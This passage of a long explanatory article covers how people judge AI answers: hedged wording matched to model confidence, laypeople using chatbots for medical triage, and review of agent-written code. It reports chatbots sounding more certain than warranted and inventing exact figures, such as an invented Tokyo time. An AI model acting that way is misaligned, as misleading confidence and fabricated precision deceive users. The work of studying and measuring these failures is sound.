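| Readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Calibration gap, before and after | 16.0 → 4.6 | 13.7 → 7.1 | 2.4 → −3.0 |
| **Discrimination (%)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 75.1 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| Readers, default explanations | 58.9 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Readers, matched wording | 69.4 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Discrimination gap, before and after | 16.2 → 5.7 | 14.4 → 9.4 | 18.8 → 9.2 |

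Matching narrowed both gaps for all three models. With GPT-4o mini, readers became better calibrated than the model, whose confidence in its trivia answers was somewhat too low.

The matched results probably slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings used to measure those results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' discrimination was 64.9% and their calibration error was 20.3 points, both still better than with default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

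How much readers overtrust a chatbot also depends on the questions. The researchers chose questions that evenly covered the range of model confidence, so difficult ones were unusually common. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A reader who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be 17 points too trusting on the selected questions and 5 points too cautious on the larger set. On either set, that reader could not tell which answers were wrong.

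### From a probability to a phrase to a guess

Information can disappear when the model turns a probability into words, and again when the reader turns those words into a guess. A default explanation can sound equally sure whether the model's confidence is 46% or 95%. Using three standard phrases instead preserves some of the difference, but 30% and 64% both become "I am not sure".

If a model's confidence were calibrated and spread evenly from 25% to 100%, its exact probabilities would rank a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time. Replacing those probabilities with three phrases, using the cut-offs for GPT-3.5, would lower that to 72%, counting ties as half. This loss of about 5 points is close to the 5.7-point gap between GPT-3.5 and readers who saw matched wording. Those readers therefore seem to have recovered nearly all the information in the phrases, so most of the loss with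 default explanations probably came from GPT-3.5's prose. With the other two models, the remaining gap was more than 9 points, so readers probably lost some information as well.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound so sure. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations, which may also be more convincing than they should be. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may produce the text most likely to follow, which is an argument for that answer. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

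Asking a model to sound unsure also changed the content of its explanations. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers may therefore have reacted to contradictions or weaker arguments as well as to the opening phrase.

Uncertain wording helps only if it matches the model's confidence. When the opening phrases were unrelated to confidence, readers' discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 54% for long explanations, compared with 59–60% for default explanations. A chatbot that hedges at random can therefore leave readers less able to spot its mistakes than one that never hedges.

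### Longer explanations, more trust

The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. The bare answers had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase expressing confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least. But their discrimination, or how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare answers, a difference that chance could explain.

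Most of these readers couldn't check the reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better than the rest at judging GPT-3.5's answers, but a self-rating is a weak measure of expertise. But the loan evaluators in Tian Lu's field experiment used an algorithm's reasons to better choose when to overrule it. A longer answer may therefore help readers who know the subject but only reassure those who don't.

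### What matched wording is worth

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve participants' own answers. They could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but didn't know what to answer instead. The wording would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer.

Suppose a reader loses 10 points by acting on a wrong answer and 2 points by looking up the right one. The reader should look it up whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, meaning confidence is below 80%. If the model's confidence is again calibrated and spread evenly from 25% to 100%, the average losses are as follows.

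| What the reader relies on | Cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| A belief that the chatbot is almost always right | 375 |
| The chatbot's average accuracy, 62.5% | 200 |
| Three phrases and how often each is right | 175 |
| The exact percentage | 173 |

Correcting the reader's general level of trust saves the most, because a reader who knows the average accuracy will look up every answer. The phrases save another 25 by showing which answers don't need checking, and the exact percentage saves only 2 more. But these phrases happen to suit this reader. If looking something up costs 5, the threshold falls to 50%, in the middle of the range covered by "not sure". The reader's cost is then 348 with the phrases and 333 with the exact percentage.

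A display of confidence can't be more informative than the confidence score behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well such scores separate right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds that discrimination is mostly between 70% and 85%. In the paper's example, a model that reduces its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

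When a chatbot writes its confidence as a percentage, that number may be less informative than its internal probability, because Dai and Wang found that models use few of the possible values. The written numbers can also be too high. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a comparison of people and four language models on trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and a picture-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do.

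### Exact figures as a sign of knowledge

Readers may take exact figures as evidence that an answer is right. A neighbour who says a house sold for "397,250" has probably seen the contract, while one who says "about 400,000" may be guessing. The inference is reasonable as long as people usually give exact figures only when they have a source.

People seem to trust AI-generated information more when its numbers are precise. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of how consumers respond to precise and imprecise numbers from AI. Consumers rated information with precise numbers more favorably and were more likely to say they would act on it. The researchers attribute this to greater trust, and their statistical analysis supported that explanation. The studies predate ChatGPT, so they don't show how people respond after years of using chatbots that make mistakes.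 Greater trust also helps consumers only if the added digits contain real information.

Too much precision can make a number less persuasive to experts. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) studied negotiations over property, cars and other goods. The more precise the opening price, the more it influenced amateurs' counteroffers. Precision also influenced experts, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they took it as a sign of incompetence unless the person making the offer gave reasons for the figure. These offers came from people, but an engineer might distrust a chatbot's estimate to the cent for similar reasons, while a homeowner might find it reassuring.

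### Answers more exact than the model's knowledge

An exact figure is weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a language model, because the model can produce extra digits without a source for them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes an October 2024 exchange in which someone asked a commercial chatbot for the current time in Tokyo. The chatbot invented an answer, 3:47 PM, which looked as if it came from a clock because it was exact to the minute. When the user questioned the answer, the chatbot apologised.

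Training may encourage chatbots to give specific answers even when they are wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that instructions for people who rate chatbot responses have often told them to prefer specific ones. A model trained on those ratings can be rewarded more for a wrong date than for a vague but correct answer, unless the raters check the date.

A chatbot can also express doubt by giving a less exact answer. "Probably 10 March 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, whereas "1879" gives only the part the model can support. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models, with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, to answer this way.

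Researchers asked each model the same question 20 times, for example when a famous person was born, and looked for the most exact answer that at least 16 responses supported. If the responses gave different days but 18 of them agreed on 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If the responses didn't agree even on a broad answer, they trained it to say that it didn't know. They used agreement among each model's own responses instead of the true date to teach the model to answer only as exactly as its knowledge allowed.

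Accuracy alone would be a poor test of this training, because a model could be right every time by naming only the century. The researchers therefore gave correct answers more credit if they were more exact. A correct answer scores

log(1,000 ÷ *w*) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ 1/365),

where *w* is the length in years of the period it names. A full date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. No answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1.

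Under this scoring, a model that is certain of the year should give the full date only if its chance *q* of getting it right is above 77%. Giving the date scores *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, on average, compared with 0.54 for giving just the year. At 60%, the model should therefore give just the year. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong date is. For someone writing a birthday card, the year is useless and a 60% guess might be worth having. A biographer may consider a wrong date much worse than a missing one.

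For people who weren't in the training data, the share of correct answers about dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. The average score rose for all four models, by 0.18 to 0.77, so the gains didn't come only from vague answers. The researchers also compared the trained models with a simpler method that shortened all of a model's overly exact answers to the same level, such as the year. Even at the level that scored best on the test questions, this method did worse than training for the three smaller models. Making answers less exact worked better when it depended on what the model knew about each person.

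The trained models also gave coarser answers more often when the original model was less confident, including on questions about other subjects. But agreement among 20 responses doesn't guarantee they are right, because a model can give the same false date every time. The researchers didn't test whether readers made better decisions with the coarser answers.

For longer texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes replacing only the details in which the model has low confidence. A designer sets how confident the model must be in a detail to keep it. A higher threshold removes more errors but also more correct information.

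### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including how they should handle uncertainty. An early version included "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among its default behaviours, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2025 version listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

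The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It organises its guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice.

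Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that its standards of honesty include being "calibrated". Mowshowitz also contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's emphasis on rules.

The evidence from Steyvers and colleagues supports asking models to state their uncertainty, but shows that truthfulness and calibration aren't enough. A chatbot that ended every answer with "I could be wrong" would be truthful but wouldn't help readers decide which answers to check. A chatbot that gave its average accuracy as the chance that each answer was right would be calibrated, but as unhelpful as the frost forecast that never changes. To be useful, a chatbot also has to express doubt more often when it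 is wrong than when it is right.

OpenAI has recently moved towards shorter answers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an update in May that reduced overly long responses in ChatGPT. Another update, on the same day as the new Model Spec, made GPT-6 more concise for people on free or cheaper plans. The experiments suggest that shorter answers could reduce unearned trust without making mistakes harder to spot, at least for short factual questions and readers who can't check the reasoning. Shortening answers by leaving out statements of uncertainty would do harm, and in the study an answer that included one took only about nine words.

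OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of these tests. Tests of a model's answers can show whether it expresses doubt when it should. To find out whether readers then trust the right answers more than the wrong ones, OpenAI would also have to ask readers to judge the answers.

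## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, researchers chose the questions and participants judged the answers. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom write the question themselves, so they can leave out something important. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care.

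In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models full descriptions of patients, and the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models about the same patients did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

### Ten patients and five choices

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers counted every condition on the combined list as relevant. The scenarios also included details about the patient's life and medical history that were unrelated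 to the problem, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose an action and named all the conditions they considered relevant to it. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

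| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| **Chose the right action** | | | |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
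| Participant, in the final answer | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that chatbot users did no better than the control group. They did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that its members succeeded a little under half the time. The control group was also more likely to name the conditions that the doctors considered dangerous. The groups chose the right action about equally often, in 43% of cases overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

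### Where the right condition dropped out

Accuracy first fell when users described the scenario to the model. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of chats, compared with 95% when given the scenario directly. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes in answer to a question from the model. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

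In one conversation about gallstones, the user told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. Other errors had more to do with the models. Two replies focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model began with a correct answer but added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

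The second loss, between the chat and the participant's answer, was larger. In at least a third of all conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition and the participant left it out of their final answer. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* explains that participants didn't always notice or remember the diagnosis.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the chat. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, but its users listed fewer relevant conditions on average than GPT-4o's users.

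The scoring didn't penalise wrong answers, so participants could have done much better by copying down every condition the chatbot named. They would have given a correct answer about 69% of the time, easily beating the control group, but the list wouldn't necessarily have helped them decide whether to call an ambulance.

### One headache, two replies

In the scenario about bleeding on the brain, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. He also has a stiff neck, and light hurts his eyes. He needs emergency care.

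One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but didn't mention that the pain had started suddenly. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, water and painkillers. The chatbot also advised consulting a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, but it didn't ask how the headache had begun. The reply mentioned no dangerous condition, so a participant who followed it exactly would have stayed at home.

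A second participant wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the participant to go to an emergency room or call emergency services.

Bean and colleagues point out that only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset. That detail should have affected GPT-4o's reply, because it is one of the main signs that distinguish a brain bleed from a migraine. But the first participant had reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are warning signs of meningitis. The second participant also described the pain more strongly and asked what to do. Since a model's replies vary by chance, one reply to each message can't show how much any of these differences mattered. A doctor who heard the first account would probably have asked when the pain began.

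### From a list of conditions to an action

A choice among five actions holds at most 2.3 bits, and the name of a condition affects that choice only if it points to a different action. Acting on the most likely condition can also be a mistake. Suppose a headache has a 95% chance of being a migraine and a 5% chance of being a brain bleed. If staying at home with a bleed is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the patient should go whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1%, by the same rule as for covering fruit trees. A patient who acts only on the most likely diagnosis will stay at home, even though a 5% chance of a bleed is enough to justify going. This may be one reason participants underestimated urgency, but the trial didn't test it.

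The models weren't very good at choosing actions either. Given the full scenario, they were right 56.3% of the time on average, so participants who passed on every detail and followed the model's recommendation would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. The gap between models and participants was about 13 percentage points for actions, compared with more than 60 for conditions. For Llama 3, the gap in actions could have been due to chance. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the Mass General Brigham hospital group, told The New York Times that models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

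A chatbot can also give medically sound advice without making clear what the reader should do. *CARE-Bench* describes replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving the reader to decide which applies. In one of its examples, weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only self-care. *CARE-Bench* argues that when a user's description leaves both possibilities open, a chatbot may do better to ask a specific question and add a brief safety warning than to write a long answer covering everything.

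### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

The three models usually pass medical exams. Bean and colleagues tested them on 236 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA collection, covering the same conditions, and compared the scores with participants' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The models' exam scores were higher than participants' success rates at naming conditions in all 30 cases, and higher than their success rates at choosing actions in 26. Exam scores on a condition were almost no help in predicting how well people would do with the model's help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

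An exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a case written up with those facts. Doctors close this gap by asking about the patient's history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. An exam that supplies the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis, and it also leaves out explaining the result to the patient.

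Simulated patients should in principle test the whole conversation, but they did much better than people when Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant in 300 conversations. GPT-4o read the scenario, described the symptoms in everyday language, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

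The simulated participants' results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated participants did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants chose the right action only 2 to 3 points more often. Simulated and real participants' results for naming conditions were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated participants chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people given the same scenario varied widely. A simulated patient based on one model probably picks out much the same facts each time, and it doesn't forget a diagnosis it has just read.

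Designers can make simulated patients less helpful. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gives them different ways of talking, and in its example, a patient's vague description of heart failure leads the model to a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians who questioned the simulated patients reached the correct diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. The physicians also needed fewer exchanges, about 7 compared with 12. This test can reveal poor questioning, but it ends with the diagnosis, so it can't detect the second and larger loss that Bean and colleagues found.

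### Written scenarios and real illness

The trial may exaggerate the problem. People may describe an invented patient differently from how they describe their own health, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University said in the New York Times article reprinted by The Star. A person in pain can tell a chatbot exactly where it hurts, while a participant can only look for the answer in the text. Participants also earned just £2.25 each and had no illness to worry about, so they may have taken less care. However, real patients have no written list of their symptoms to copy from, and fear may make them less clear.

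Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, analysed 11,000 real conversations about health and also found incomplete descriptions, which suggests that the missing details weren't just a product of the trial. Some users asked leading questions, which can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them. But chat logs don't show what users did next or what a doctor would have advised, so they can't be used to measure how often users chose correctly, as the trial did.

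The question about conditions may also have made participants look less informed than they were. They were asked to name the conditions relevant to their decision, so someone who had read about gallstones but dismissed them might not have named them. The measure of actions doesn't have this problem, and it shows no benefit from chatbots either.

The models in the trial are now old. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had phased out the version tested and that its newer models answer health questions much better. By the company's figures, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which could reduce the first loss. Better medical knowledge alone could do little to help models name conditions, because they could already name the right one in 95% of cases, but it could improve their advice about what to do.

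### Chatbots that ask first

A chatbot's questions help only if people answer them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, developed a Google chatbot that asks users for missing details. In their first small study, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer. In the second, the chatbot gave long answers with questions scattered through them, and only one of ten people answered the questions directly. The others often didn't notice the questions or took them as rhetorical. A third version put the questions in the main column and the chatbot's current best answer in a column beside it.

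In the final study, 130 people used this two-column chatbot and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for their own health questions. The new chatbot's first reply included a specific question about the user's situation in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged five turns with the new chatbot and about three with the ordinary one. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction but did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Sayres and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their answers worse.

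Google's researchers have also tested a medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Its full list of suggestions included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%.

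AMIE therefore seems able to collect enough information from real patients, at least under these conditions. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, a doctor watched every chat, and patients had to use a computer instead of a phone. The study had no comparison group, and the patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have influenced some final diagnoses. Most importantly, the patients already had an appointment with a doctor, so they didn't have to decide what to do on their own.

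### Users with medical training

Medical training should help with both losses, since a trained user knows which details to give and can better judge the reply. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and the others did so 32.4% of the time. In a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right, compared with none of the others. These students made far better use of the model's knowledge than the public did, although they worked on specialist cases and only had to name a disease.

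Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists given an AI model's probabilities showed a similar pattern. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

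In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to treat real patients with or without an AI system that checked their notes and offered advice. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI system and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the system wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

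Clinicians didn't act on much of the system's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert, the system's most serious warning, and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in just 28.4%. Clear warnings and medical training therefore didn't prevent good advice from being lost, as Bean and colleagues saw happen between the chatbot's reply and the user's decision.

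### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer chatbots ask more questions, and patients seem willing to answer them, so the first loss has probably shrunk. None of these later studies measured whether members of the public chose the right action on their own, so they can't show that the overall gap has narrowed.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a trial with 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, according to its listing on AI Analytics. According to another copy of the registration, on Syfrah, participants read one of 48 short cases, gave their own diagnosis and choice of care, and then revised them with the help of either DeepSeek or a search engine. Recording both answers can show whether a chatbot corrected a person's mistake or led them to abandon a good first guess, which Bean and colleagues' design couldn't show.

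Other researchers have tried to give users a single recommendation. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides users through flowcharts chosen from a set of 100 from the American Medical Association. The right flowchart was among its first three choices 95% of the time, and it interpreted users' replies correctly at 99% of the steps. But all the users were simulated, and Bean and colleagues' results show that such scores may be a poor guide to how the chatbot would perform with real users.

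A trial in Lahore, Pakistan, tests both changes with people. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a version of GPT-4o that must ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything. It then fills in a fixed template with the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each, and one recommended level of care with a short reason. The researchers plan to compare it with standard GPT-4o among 220 people and expect to finish in July 2027. If the new version does better, they won't know whether the questions or the template made the difference, but they could rule out better medical knowledge because both groups use the same model.

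## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programmers who skip lines when they review AI-written code take a risk, because a computer may run any line they accept, including lines they never read. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache, by contrast, can skip most of the reply and still choose the right action. AI coding agents search a project, edit its files and run its tests with little supervision, and they can produce more lines in a day than their users can check.

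Suppose a bank asks an agent to block withdrawals larger than the customer's balance. The code should reject a withdrawal if `amount > balance`, but the agent writes `amount >= balance`, so customers can't withdraw their full balance. The error is one extra character in a change that might run to 400 lines. A grower deciding whether to cover the trees can usually ignore the last digit of a 37% frost forecast, but nobody can tell in advance which characters of a program are safe to ignore.

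### What a reviewer has to establish

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which is a request for the people in charge to add, or "merge", the edits. The reviewer sees a description, the removed and added lines in different colours, and the results of automated tests. The new lines may depend on unchanged code in other files, which the reviewer has to open separately.

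Before approving a change, the reviewer has to make sure that it does what was asked, that it doesn't break anything else, and that someone understands it well enough to maintain it. The reviewer can take some of this on trust if a colleague wrote the code, or ask them, but if an agent wrote it, the person who submitted it may not understand it.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about code written by people and code written by AI.

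| Answer | Code by people | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had high or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approved mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocked approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Paused the review if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers show what reviewers believe they do, which may be stricter than what they do on a busy day. Being asked about both kinds of code together may also have led them to exaggerate the difference.

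An approval can also leave out part of what the reviewer decided. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and someone using the lead account merged them without the fix.

### One day's code

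In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four files to review, averaging 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. A participant who used all the time would read roughly 460 lines an hour. Those who finished early read faster, but real changes probably take longer to review, because the researchers had removed code that depended on other files.

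Suppose a programmer named Lena has three hours a day for review, enough for about 1,390 lines at that rate. The daily outputs in the table are assumptions chosen to show how quickly the share she can read falls as output grows.

| Lines from agents in a day | Hours to read them all | Share Lena reads in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 6,000 | 13 | 23% |
| 20,000 | 43 | 7% |

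If faults are spread evenly through 6,000 lines, Lena will see about 23% of the faulty lines, and she may not recognise the faults in them. But suppose 1,200 of the lines handle money or passwords and contain 80% of the serious faults. If Lena reads those first and then spends her remaining time on the rest, she will see about 81% of the serious faults. A label that reliably marked each file as "risky" or "routine" would therefore help her more than tripling her reading speed, although it carries at most one bit per file.

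At the start-up in *Who Approved This?*, engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. An engineer who spent three hours a day on review would have 28 minutes per approval, enough to read about 210 lines at Lena's rate. The start-up's records don't show how closely anyone read the code.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools were the only reviewers for most of the rest. A person had left a review on 16%.

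That figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on people's requests.

These records are a poor measure of how carefully people read the code. A reviewer may study the code and merge it without commenting, or write "lgtm" ("looks good to me") after a glance.

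Acceptance rates are easier to measure, but they vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged requests needed no further changes, so projects accepted about 46% of all the requests as submitted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average acceptance rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. Codex did best on documentation, where an error is less likely to stop a program from working.

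*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people to find out whether accepted code later caused problems. The sample had equal numbers from each group at the same stage of each project. The two groups changed similar numbers of lines overall, though Claude Code's requests were larger than people's and Copilot's were smaller. Maintainers merged the agents' requests slightly sooner. The median request in each group received one comment, but the average was 2.24 for agents and 1.54 for people because a few of the agents' requests attracted long discussions.

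The researchers then searched for later edits whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and traced the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. Agents' requests introduced bugs negligibly less often than people's. This is fairly good evidence that merged agent code was no worse than merged human code in these projects. However, reviewers had already rejected other agent code, and agents may have received easier tasks. The method also misses bugs that nobody had fixed by November 2025, when the data ended and the agents' code was at most about a year old.

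Other studies disagree about how much work agents' code creates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies using the same large dataset have reached opposite conclusions about size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

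### How well people find the faults

The complexity of code seems to affect reviewers' decisions more than being told that an AI wrote it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The revision was correct for some participants and wrong for others. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, while the label had no detectable effect.

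The eye-tracking experiment suggests one reason the label might not help. People had written all the code, but Khojah and colleagues labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign that they inspected the code more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

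People can also misjudge the code they produce with AI. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Current agents are much stronger than the assistants of that time and may make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer still needs to know which changes contain mistakes.

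### Whether agents save time after checking

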